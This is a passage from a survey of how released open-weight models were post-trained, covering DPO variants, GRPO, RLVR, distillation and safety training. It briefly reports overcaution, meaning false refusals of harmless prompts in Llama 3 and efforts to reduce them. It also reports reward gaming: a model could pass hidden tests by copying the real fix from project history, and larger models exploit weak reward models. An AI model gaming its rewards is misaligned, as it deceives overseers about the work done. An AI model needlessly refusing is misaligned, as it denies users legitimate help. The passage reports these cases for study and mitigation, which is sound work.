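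SimPO (simple preference optimization) compares answers by their average log-probability. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning that builds on the method, explains that this matches training more closely to how a model generates text. SimPO also adds a target margin, γ, by which the chosen answer's scaled score should exceed the rejected answer's. If the averages are −1.0 for the chosen answer A and −1.2 for the rejected answer B, with a scaling factor β of 2 and γ of 1, the loss is 1.04. A already scores higher, but the scaled difference is only 0.4, which is less than the margin of 1.

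Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5, which is also the gap between +2 and −3, so the loss is zero and this pair doesn't change the model. DPO would keep widening the gap.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term, weighted by λ, to ordinary SFT, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate stage. The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the typical probability of a token in that answer. With the averages from the SimPO example, the odds are 0.58 for A and 0.43 for B, and the preference term is 0.55 before weighting.

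Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) makes the largest change to the data. *KTO* (2024) describes learning from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, which is the kind of label a thumbs-up button produces. The method compares each answer with a baseline, z, that reflects how far the model has moved overall. (The formula in the table leaves out optional weights for the two kinds of answer.) With z at 0, A contributes a loss of 0.45 and B contributes 0.43, and the two answers don't have to be paired. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to improve factual accuracy, states that KTO works well with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. The KTO paper concludes that no single loss is best everywhere.

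### What developers did with DPO

According to Lambert, Sequence Likelihood Calibration, a method of the same kind, came out slightly before DPO but did not catch on, through "a combination of luck and effectiveness". DPO also had a slow start while people worked out suitable data and settings, especially the surprisingly low learning rates it needs. Lambert credits Zephyr-β, a chat model that Hugging Face released in October 2023, with starting the trend of using DPO. The Allen Institute's Tülu 2 followed within weeks.

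Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) 14 months after the DPO paper. It trained Llama 3 in six rounds of SFT followed by DPO (β = 0.1), with new human comparisons for each round. Annotators chose between two answers from different models, rated how strongly they preferred their choice, and sometimes edited it to improve it further. Meta discarded pairs with only a slight preference. It partly addressed the problem of stale data by relying mainly on the newest pairs for DPO, because the best models from the previous rounds had written them and they resembled what the current model would write.

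Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO took less computation on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. DPO replaced the reinforcement learning loop, but Meta still trained a reward model and used it to choose the best of typically 10 to 30 candidate answers to each prompt. The chosen answers then became examples for SFT.

Meta made two changes to the loss. It excluded the special tokens that mark, for instance, the end of a turn. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or broke off abruptly. It also added a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely:

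loss = DPO loss − 0.2 × log p_new(A)

This term addresses the weakness in DPO. If it uses the whole answer's log-probability, the loss is 0.6 higher for log-ratios of −1 and −6 than for +2 and −3. Meta notes that Pang and colleagues had used a similar term earlier in 2024. An uptake survey limited to named variants would miss this term, although it is a published fix that reached one of the most widely used open-weight models.

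The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), published the same month, describes a two-part process. In the offline part, Alibaba ran DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. Some came from human rankings, but Alibaba produced many automatically, for example by pairing a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one. In the online part, the current model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and Alibaba ran DPO on that pair. Like Meta, Alibaba kept a reward model and used DPO to update the model being trained.

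Qwen2's developers also used the Online Merging Optimizer, which blends each update with the weight changes from SFT, to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that OpenAI had noticed in InstructGPT. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports tests on several models. On the smallest, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, ordinary training left the benchmark average unchanged at 41.8, so there was no overall tax to reduce. Two versions of the optimizer raised the average by 0.3 and 0.5 points, compared with 0.4 for a plain KL penalty. But both versions improved scores for conversation quality, which the penalty barely changed.

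The Allen Institute used length-normalized DPO for *Tulu 3* (2024), with β set to 5, after an early trial in which it was the only method to beat the SFT starting point. For each prompt, four models drawn from a larger pool wrote answers, and GPT-4o, not a human, rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average was paired as the chosen one with a random lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. This produced about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one. The team found that adding new prompts helped, as did including answers from the Tulu model itself, while making extra pairs from the same prompts did little.

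Tülu 3 is hard to classify because its report is inconsistent about the source of length normalization. A footnote traces the method to the original DPO paper and credits the SimPO paper with finding settings that work, but two table captions credit the SimPO paper with the method itself. Either way, the SimPO paper influenced a released model that did not use SimPO. Tülu 3 is best recorded as using length-normalized DPO and citing SimPO.

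Tülu 3 also weakens one of the practical arguments for SimPO, that dropping the reference model saves memory. *SimPO* (2024) notes in a footnote that DPO could be just as efficient if programmers ran the reference model separately. The Allen Institute did this by computing and storing the reference probabilities before training, which gave DPO much of the same saving without a new loss. Lambert puts the saving at half of peak memory.

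Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds of DPO. The first used pivotal token search, a technique Microsoft developed based on the observation that a few tokens often determine whether a solution succeeds. Microsoft gives the example of a math solution in which GPT-4o reached the right answer despite generating an unhelpful token. If that solution were the chosen answer in an ordinary preference pair, DPO would reinforce the unhelpful token too.

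The search works as follows:

1. Start from a question and a complete answer.
2. At a given point in the answer, have the model finish it many times and check what share of the results are correct.
3. Split the answer into shorter and shorter segments, and drop those that barely change that share.
4. Keep the single tokens that change it sharply.
5. Make a pair from one token that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it, with the question and the answer so far as the prompt.

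The preferred and rejected completions differ in one token, so DPO acts on that token alone. The rejected token need not be an error. In one example, the model could clear the fractions in an equation in two equally valid ways, but it was more likely to reach the correct answer after one of them. Microsoft used questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. The method works only where a program can check the answer, so the model learns about correctness from these pairs and hardly anything about human preferences.

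For the second round, Microsoft collected about 850,000 pairs of full-length responses written by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, with GPT-4o as the judge. The two rounds improved different skills. Phi-4's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 77.1 after SFT to 80.5 after the pivotal-token round, but only to 77.6 when Microsoft ran the second round alone. Its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 56.7 to 75.4 with both rounds. A GPT-4 model grades that benchmark, so some of the gain may come from the grader's similarity to GPT-4o, which judged the training pairs. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 66.2 to 63.0.

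In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute stopped using a judge to choose between answers when training its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. Further SFT on answers from the reasoning model Qwen3 32B had made Olmo worse. The institute then paired those same answers with ones from Qwen3 0.6B, always treated the larger model's answer as chosen, and ran DPO on 200,000 prompts. The idea, called delta learning, is that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, so a pair can help even if imitating the better answer no longer does.

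DPO raised the score of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME math contest and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding benchmark. Its average safety score barely changed, from 64.8 to 65.3. Only about 6% of the prompts came from safety datasets, and the Olmo 3 report presents the stage as a way to improve reasoning. The grid should therefore record Olmo 3 as using DPO mainly for capability. It should do the same for Phi-4's first round of DPO, where "unknown + safety data" made up about 1% of the pairs. Both models use a method that came from alignment research, but counting them as evidence that such research reached a release would be misleading about what the method was used for.

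### The panel's preference column

In the table below, "open" means a cell has no entry yet. This is a weaker claim than "not stated", which would require searching all of a model's documents and finding no answer.

| Model | DPO | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No | PPO with reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Llama 3 | Yes | Six rounds on human comparisons |
| Qwen2 | Yes | Offline pairs, then online pairs picked by a reward model |
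| Tülu 3 | Yes | Length-normalized, on GPT-4o ratings |
| Phi-4 | Yes | Pivotal tokens, then GPT-4o judgments |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | GRPO with reward models trained on preferences |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Answers from a strong and a weak model |
| Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, GLM-4.5 | Open | |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| MiMo Flash V2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4, Inkling | Open | |

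For 2023–24, four of the six models used DPO and one did not, so the share is between 67% and 83%, depending on the sixth. That is high for a method first published in May 2023, only two months before Llama 2 came out. The bounds for 2025 (17% to 100%) and 2026 (0% to 100%) are too wide to be useful, so the column shows rapid uptake but can't show whether use later declined. In one clear case of continued use, the Allen Institute used DPO for Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

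The four developers of the five models marked "yes" say they used DPO or length-normalized DPO. None reports training the released weights with IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO. Lambert thinks the choice among such methods matters far less than the starting model and the data, which would explain why developers saw little reason to switch.

Some variants may have reached models outside the panel: APO in Hugging Face's SmolLM3, RPO in NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, SimPER in LG's EXAONE 4 and QRPO in the Swiss model Apertus. The evidence for the first two is secondhand and doesn't name the variant. The Olmo 3 report describes SmolLM3 as trained with SFT and DPO but without reinforcement learning, and Lambert lists Nemotron-4 340B among models that used "DPO or its variants". That justifies a "yes" for the DPO family in both models. All four variants should stay unconfirmed in the grid until a coder has the supporting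 sentence from the developer's own report.

### Preference pairs in 2026

Some developers still use preference pairs but have moved them to a later stage. For the reasoning versions of *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral ran online DPO as a final step, after reinforcement learning for reasoning, to improve conversation and instruction-following. It removed the model's reasoning before a reward model scored the answers, so the score depended only on what a user would read. In Olmo 3, DPO comes before reinforcement learning and contributes to the model's reasoning.

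Other developers reuse published preference pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO on the preference data that the Allen Institute had released for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. At first, this made the model less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and training normally includes a mechanism that spreads the work evenly among them. The developers had configured that mechanism for much higher learning rates than DPO uses. After they switched it off, DPO improved the model's helpfulness and preserved its reasoning. The same recipe had worked without adjustment on a conventional model. Many of the largest recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, so a developer who tried DPO once and saw scores fall could easily have misidentified the cause.

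Delta learning may not transfer well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested pairs in which one fixed model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, such datasets raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for a more varied preference dataset made for Olmo 2. Answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the models that wrote Olmo 3 Think's pairs, added only 0.17. This suggests that how well the recipe works depends on the model being trained. It doesn't contradict the Allen Institute's gains, because the models in this test were far smaller than Olmo 3 32B and had already been through post-training. For the non-reasoning Olmo 3 Instruct, the Allen Institute added pairs labeled by a judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

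Academics also continue to work on the DPO loss, often using Olmo models. *GAW-PO* (2026) proposes giving tokens different weights in preference optimization. Its experiments start from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and use about 209,000 preference pairs, 80% of those the Allen Institute prepared for that model's own DPO stage. Because the Allen Institute publishes its intermediate checkpoints and data, this setup is closer to real post-training than most university groups could arrange on their own.

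NVIDIA appears to have moved away from training directly on preference pairs, though it still trains on preferences through a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025), which is newer than Nemotron-4 despite its number, went through SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model that writes out its judgments. For the larger model in the panel, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* lists SFT, verifiable rewards and repeated distillation from several teachers, with no DPO stage. A second NVIDIA guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback. NVIDIA notes that the recipe doesn't fully reproduce the reinforcement learning stage, so it isn't enough evidence to conclude that the model was trained without DPO.

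Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* describes no DPO stage for Inkling, the first open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. According to Raschka, post-training began with SFT on synthetic answers from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and used most of its compute for reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million sampled attempts. Inkling may still have inherited some effects of preference training from the models that generated those answers.

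## Reinforcement learning and distillation methods in released models

DPO spread partly because it let developers skip the reinforcement learning loop. DeepSeek-R1 brought the loop back with an algorithm that needs less memory than PPO. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train specialist models, which they distill into one model. DPO came from a university, but companies developed most of these methods.

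### From rejection sampling and PPO to GRPO

Meta trained Llama 2 in several rounds, which Lambert and Timbers summarize as rejection sampling followed by PPO. In rejection sampling, a reward model picks the best of several answers, and SFT trains the model to imitate it. Meta kept this step for Llama 3. In the salty sea example, answer A has a reward of 1.2 and answer B has a reward of 0.2, so a batch of one A and three Bs would leave only A in the training data. The model would learn nothing from the three Bs, whereas PPO would make them less likely.

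PPO uses a lot of memory because it keeps four models loaded. *Reviewing Post-Training Techniques from Recent Open LLMs*, a blog post, lists them as the model in training, a frozen reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model estimates how well an unfinished answer will score. PPO needs this estimate because a reward of 0.8 could be good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. It subtracts the estimate from the reward to get the advantage, which determines whether training makes a token more or less likely. The value model is often about as large as the reward model, and its training can be unstable.

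GRPO, from DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, does without the value model. It works out what to expect from other answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores each answer.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average answer less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

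If the model tries a math problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the first answer were the only correct one, its advantage would be +1.73 and each wrong answer would get −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports this for easy problems late in training and hard ones early on. Z.ai therefore adjusted the difficulty of the problems as the model improved.

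GRPO saves the memory and computation that a value model would take, but it needs several answers to every prompt. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using 32 per prompt in its reasoning stage. The feedback is also crude, because every token in a correct answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that belong to a mistake the model later corrected.

Developers have since removed more of PPO's components. GLM-4.5 uses GRPO without the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so its training doesn't need that model either. If a program checks the answers, the reward model is also unnecessary, leaving only the model being trained.

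### RLVR and the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

In RLVR, a program supplies the reward. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), the Tülu 3 paper named the method and DeepSeek-R1 popularized it. RLVR and GRPO need separate columns because RLVR is a source of reward, while GRPO is an algorithm for learning from it. Tülu 3, for example, used RLVR with PPO.

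A model can sometimes earn the reward in RLVR without solving the task itself. The reward is therefore a little less exact than Lambert suggests when he contrasts it with the learned proxy in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which a model can over-optimize. When NVIDIA trained a software engineering specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra, hidden tests decided whether the model had fixed a bug. The model could have passed them by finding the real fix in the project's history, so NVIDIA deleted all later changes from each copy of the code and blocked the commands that could download them again.

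DeepSeek-R1 combined RLVR with several older methods. Lambert and Timbers give the order as follows:

1. DeepSeek ran GRPO directly on a pretrained model, with no SFT. The result, R1-Zero, helped to seed the reasoning behavior for the main run.
2. It then started again from the pretrained model with a "cold-start" round of SFT.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning.
4. Rejection sampling produced answers for another round of SFT.
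5. A final round of reinforcement learning added helpfulness and harmlessness to the goals.
6. DeepSeek distilled the finished model into smaller ones.

In the last step, the smaller models trained on text generated by R1. This is off-policy distillation, which Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush of Harvard described for translation models in 2016.

Reinforcement learning on this scale is hard for a university to study. Lambert calls the run for Olmo 3.1, an update to Olmo 3, one of the few fully open examples. It took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model was still improving when the Allen Institute had to stop the run.

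### Changes to GRPO

Researchers proposed three well-known successors to GRPO between March and July 2025. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, lets an update raise a token's probability further than it can lower it, and skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The team used it to train a model from Qwen2.5-32B, which they released. CISPO, from MiniMax, changes the limit on updates so that rare but important tokens still contribute. MiniMax used it to train MiniMax-M1. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the limit to whole answers instead of single tokens. Alibaba used it for updates to Qwen3 in mid-2025.

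Developers can adopt parts of these methods without naming them. GLM-5's training limits the change in a token's probability to 20% downward and 28% upward in each update. These are the same values as in the DAPO paper, but the description of GLM-5's algorithm credits only GRPO and a technique called IcePop.

IcePop, from Ant Group, addresses a mismatch in which the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them can compute different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. GLM-5 applies it by ignoring a token during training if one probability is more than twice the other. For example, it ignores a token with a probability of 30% in the training software and 10% in the generating software, but keeps one with probabilities of 30% and 20%.

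NVIDIA also uses IcePop for Nemotron 3 Ultra, in its distillation stage. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes discarding tokens with large discrepancies. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a similar filter, which Moonshot found essential for stable training on long tasks that involve tools. So at least four of the six models from 2026 use some version of this fix. Searching only for named successors to GRPO would miss most of these uses.

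Kimi K2.5 is a borderline case for the GRPO column. Moonshot's algorithm, adapted from its earlier K1.5 model, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The algorithm also adds its own penalty for large changes in a token's probability. The grid should list K2.5 under the broader family of methods that compare answers within a group, but not under GRPO itself.

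### Many teachers and one student

Training a model on math, code and agent tasks in a single reinforcement learning run can improve one skill at the expense of another, which Xiaomi calls the "see-saw" effect. NVIDIA describes a related problem of dilution. Its main reinforcement learning stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra used 512 prompts per batch across about 15 kinds of task, so an even split would give each kind about 34 prompts.

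One solution is to train a specialist for each skill and then combine them. DeepSeek did this for V3.2 in December 2025, according to Lambert and Timbers. It trained six specialists, distilled them into one model through SFT, and finished with a GRPO run on mixed tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced the mixed-task GRPO run with on-policy distillation for its next model.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher then gives its own probability for each token that the student chose. The advantage of a token is

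log(p_teacher / p_student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. The advantage is zero when the two probabilities are equal. GRPO with a simple pass-or-fail reward gives one score to an entire answer, while this method scores every token and doesn't need a program to check the answer.

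Two papers at ICLR 2024 developed the idea for language models. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). Gu, Dong and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, proposed MiniLLM. Both methods train the student model on text it generates, including its mistakes.

Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 report introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), according to Lambert and Timbers. After SFT, Xiaomi trained teacher models for areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety, mostly with reinforcement learning. The student model then answered prompts from all these areas, and the teacher for each area scored the student's tokens. By default, Xiaomi also added a reward for the final result.

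The student's score on the 2025 AIME math contest rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the best teacher's 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, compared with the teacher's 74.2. However, the student's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and on five of the 12 benchmarks, the best "teacher" was the student itself before distillation.

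For DeepSeek V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models with SFT and GRPO and distilled more than ten of them into one model. At each position, it compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the entire vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, not only for the token the student chose.

An example with two possible tokens shows why comparing full probability distributions might help. Suppose the student gives each token a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The exact KL divergence between student and teacher is 0.51. An estimate from one sampled token would be either −0.59 or 1.61, which is correct on average but noisy. DeepSeek reports that this noise often makes training unstable. It kept the full comparison practical by storing a compact internal state from each teacher and reconstructing the probabilities when needed.

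It is unclear whether other developers need to go this far. *MOPD* (2026), a separate paper on Xiaomi's method, compared a version that uses sampled tokens with one that uses several of the most likely tokens. The two versions scored within about two points of each other on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The choice of teacher mattered much more. When the researchers replaced the math teacher with a larger Qwen3 model from outside the student's training line, training became unstable, and the version that uses several tokens collapsed around step 18.

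**Nemotron 3 Ultra.** NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers and ran two rounds of MOPD, with new teachers for the second round starting from the model that the first had produced. It measured success by how much of the gap between student and teacher the distillation closed:

recovery = (final score − starting score) / (teacher's score − starting score)

On GDPval, a benchmark of professional office tasks, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7, closing 86% of the gap to the teacher's 49.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the student closed only 17% of the gap.

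NVIDIA's explanation is that a teacher can give feedback only on what the student generates. The reasoning teacher had been trained on a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that were not in the student's training data. If the student rarely produces that kind of reasoning, the teacher can rarely reinforce it.

The 86% recovery also depends on ordinary SFT, which is off-policy. Before distillation, NVIDIA briefly trained the student on examples from the teachers' data, because teachers from very different training pipelines didn't combine well. Without this warmup, the student reached only 35.3 on GDPval, a recovery of about 31%.

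Cheaper methods may work nearly as well as MOPD. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. But in another study it cites, on video specialists, MOPD outperformed weight averaging. The companies' own results show that MOPD improves on the starting student, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a well-tuned alternative. Developers may also have organizational reasons to choose MOPD. Lambert and Timbers note that specialists are relatively cheap to make and that the approach scales well across an organization because teams can work in parallel.

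Two of the three developers have already used MOPD again. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2.5. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an MOPD stage for NVIDIA's Super model but not for Lightning.

### GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Inkling

GLM-5 went through SFT and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. The GLM-5 report describes on-policy distillation as the final stage. This stage uses checkpoints from the end of earlier stages as teachers to restore skills that later training had weakened. Lambert and Timbers present GLM-5 as a staged recipe without MOPD, so a coder who relied on their summary might enter "no" for distillation.

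For GLM-5's on-policy distillation stage, Z.ai reused its GRPO loss but replaced the advantage with the log-ratio of the teacher's and student's probabilities. This calculation doesn't compare answers within a group, so Z.ai reduced the group size from 32 to 1. GLM-5 didn't use parallel specialists.

Moonshot also trained specialists for Kimi K2.5, but it used them earlier in post-training. These in-house expert models and two previous Kimi models generated candidate answers for SFT, which is off-policy distillation, and reinforcement learning followed. The report's account of post-training does not mention on-policy distillation.

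Thinking Machines doesn't name the algorithm behind Inkling's reinforcement learning run. It also doesn't mention using on-policy distillation in its account of Inkling, although the MiMo, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron reports all cite its 2025 post on the method.

### The panel's columns and the origin of each method

The table below combines these reports with Lambert and Timbers' summaries of Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3. The rows for those five models still need checking against the developers' own reports. As before, "open" means a cell has no entry yet.

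| Model | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | PPO, with rejection sampling | Open |
| Llama 3 | No, only rejection sampling | Open |
| Tülu 3 | RLVR with PPO | Open |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GRPO | Open |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO, partly with RLVR | Teacher for smaller models |
| GLM-4.5 | GRPO, with RLVR | Open |
| Olmo 3 | RLVR | Open |
| Qwen2, Phi-4, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss | Open | Open |
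| MiMo Flash V2 | Yes, including RLVR | On-policy, several specialists |
| GLM-5 | GRPO with IcePop | On-policy, its own earlier checkpoints |
| Kimi K2.5 | In-house method, including RLVR | Off-policy, in-house experts |
| DeepSeek V4 | GRPO, including RLVR | On-policy, more than ten specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GRPO, including RLVR | On-policy, more than ten specialists |
| Inkling | Yes, algorithm not named | Off-policy, other open-weight models |

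At least four of the six models from 2026 used on-policy distillation, a share of between 67% and 100%. The range for distillation from parallel specialists is lower, 50% to 83%, because GLM-5 used a different design. DeepSeek used GRPO in V3, R1, V3.2 and V4, which is the clearest case of a developer keeping a method.

Under the panel's rules, none of the main methods in these two columns is clearly university-led:

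| Method | Introduced by | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | OpenAI | Company-led |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | Company-led |
| RLVR | Allen Institute and University of Washington | Mixed |
| IcePop | Ant Group | Company-led |
| GKD | Google DeepMind | Company-led |
| MiniLLM | Tsinghua and Microsoft | Mixed |
| MOPD | Xiaomi | Company-led |

Rejection sampling is missing because it is a general statistical technique that no single paper introduced. The labels also do not show some academic work, such as that of the student interns who worked on GRPO and of MiniLLM's first author, who was an intern at Microsoft.

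Citations record that contribution unevenly. Xiaomi cites both GKD and MiniLLM when it introduces MOPD, and DeepSeek cites MiniLLM. When NVIDIA describes its algorithm, it cites neither and refers instead to more recent work, including the Thinking Machines post. When companies pick up a method from one another's reports, a citation count can miss the research behind it.

### Preferences, safety and reasoning

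Developers also use these methods outside reasoning and agent tasks. One of MiMo's teacher models specialized in safety, and Xiaomi had a language model score answers for helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics. NVIDIA included safety and chat in its main reinforcement learning stage, and its later teachers included one for chat and one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. In GLM-5's general stage, Z.ai rewarded correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. Safety isn't one of those goals, although Z.ai may have addressed it elsewhere.

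Reward models have changed along with the algorithms. InstructGPT's reward model returned a single number, whereas Moonshot, Z.ai, NVIDIA and DeepSeek now use generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate an answer, often against written criteria. NVIDIA found that larger models were better at exploiting weak reward models, so it built a judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. According to its report, even judges that reason before scoring had left "substantial failure cases".

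DeepSeek trained the same model to answer and to judge, and reports robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. However, a model judging its own answers may miss the mistakes it is prone to making. Human preferences still shape these models, but often through rubrics and a relatively small number of human judgments.

RLVR can also train a form of honesty. Thinking Machines rewarded Inkling for well-calibrated forecasts of real events, using scoring rules that favor accurate probabilities. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast by its squared error. If a kind of event happens 70% of the time, always predicting 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, while predicting 70% gives 0.21, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. For factual questions, the company designed rewards that made guessing worthwhile only when the model was likely to be right.

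NVIDIA trained a teacher to abstain in a similar way. On a test of avoiding false answers, Nemotron 3 Ultra's score rose from 4.8 after SFT to 46.3 after reinforcement learning and 78.7 after distillation. This is the clearest evidence in the panel's 2026 reports that MOPD can transfer alignment-relevant behavior as well as skills.

There is much less evidence on whether distillation transfers refusals or resistance to manipulation. Xiaomi's before-and-after comparison covers 12 benchmarks and NVIDIA's covers 11, but neither tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, even though both companies trained a safety teacher. In one distillation stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA gave the alignment teacher the largest share, at 30%. NVIDIA also found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, so a safety behavior could in principle appear early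 and fade before training ends.

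## Training released models to refuse harmful requests and follow rules

In the safety column of the grid, the coder records the source of the judgment about harm, which may be a reward model, a set of example answers, a written policy or a second model that screens the conversation. The name of the algorithm isn't enough, because developers teach refusals with the same algorithms they use for everything else.

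### Safety reward models and context distillation in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta first added adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers, to its ordinary SFT data, along with safe example answers. Meta then trained a separate reward model for safety and used it, with harder adversarial prompts, in rejection sampling and PPO.

Meta combined the scores of its two reward models by using the safety score if it had marked the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Suppose the earlier question about opening a neighbor's front door is marked as risky, and a lock-picking guide scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a polite refusal scores 0.3 and 0.95. Only the safety scores count for this prompt, so the refusal scores higher, 0.95 to 0.1. Both answers about the salty sea are safe, so the more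 helpful one scores higher.

The third technique, context distillation, turns an instruction into a habit:

1. Meta put a safety instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt.
2. The model wrote an answer, usually a safer one than it would have written without the instruction.
3. Meta trained the model to give that answer to the prompt alone.

A cautious instruction can also make an already good answer worse. Meta therefore used the safety reward model to decide, for each example, whether to use the distilled answer. Anthropic researchers introduced context distillation in 2021, so it counts as company-led under the origin rules.

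### Safety examples and needless refusals

For Llama 3, Meta put safety examples into both the SFT data and the preference pairs for DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* measures the result by the violation rate, which is the share of answers that break Meta's safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. A model that refuses everything would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so neither rate is very useful alone.

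To reduce false refusals, Meta wrote borderline prompts that resemble the adversarial ones but are harmless, and paired them with helpful answers. An example would be "How do I get into my own house if I've lost the key?" Meta also found that how much a model can learn about safety depends on its size, and it adjusted the mix of examples accordingly. The proportions that work for a small model in a university study may therefore be wrong for a large one.

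The Allen Institute also used safety examples for SFT and preference training in Tülu 3. Some came from datasets that its researchers had helped create, including WildJailbreak. For Olmo 3, the DPO stage barely changed the average safety score (see the section on preference training).

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) proposes reducing needless refusals by fine-tuning models to reflect on safety before they answer. It tests the idea on 15 pretrained Llama, Gemma and Falcon models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA later trained its models to do something similar, but credits an OpenAI method.

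### Written principles and policies

Human labelers are slow and disagree about what counts as harmful, so a developer can instead write down its rules and have a model apply them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, groups two well-known methods under this approach. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model critiques and compares answers against a list of principles, and its judgments replace many human judgments. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the assistant itself learns to reason about a written safety policy before answering.

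The first stage of deliberative alignment is close to context distillation. A model is given the policy, reasons about how it applies to a prompt and writes an answer. The model is then trained to produce the same reasoning and answer without being given the policy. In a second stage, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that follow the policy more likely.

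OpenAI reports using deliberative alignment for gpt-oss. Outside OpenAI, the clearest use is in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which names the method and describes how NVIDIA adapted it to make SFT data:

1. Small classifiers and existing labels sort each prompt by the kind of response it needs. The model might offer a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest.
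2. A model writes a short reasoning trace that explains why the request may be unsafe and which limits apply.
3. It writes the final answer from that trace, mentioning the policy as little as possible.
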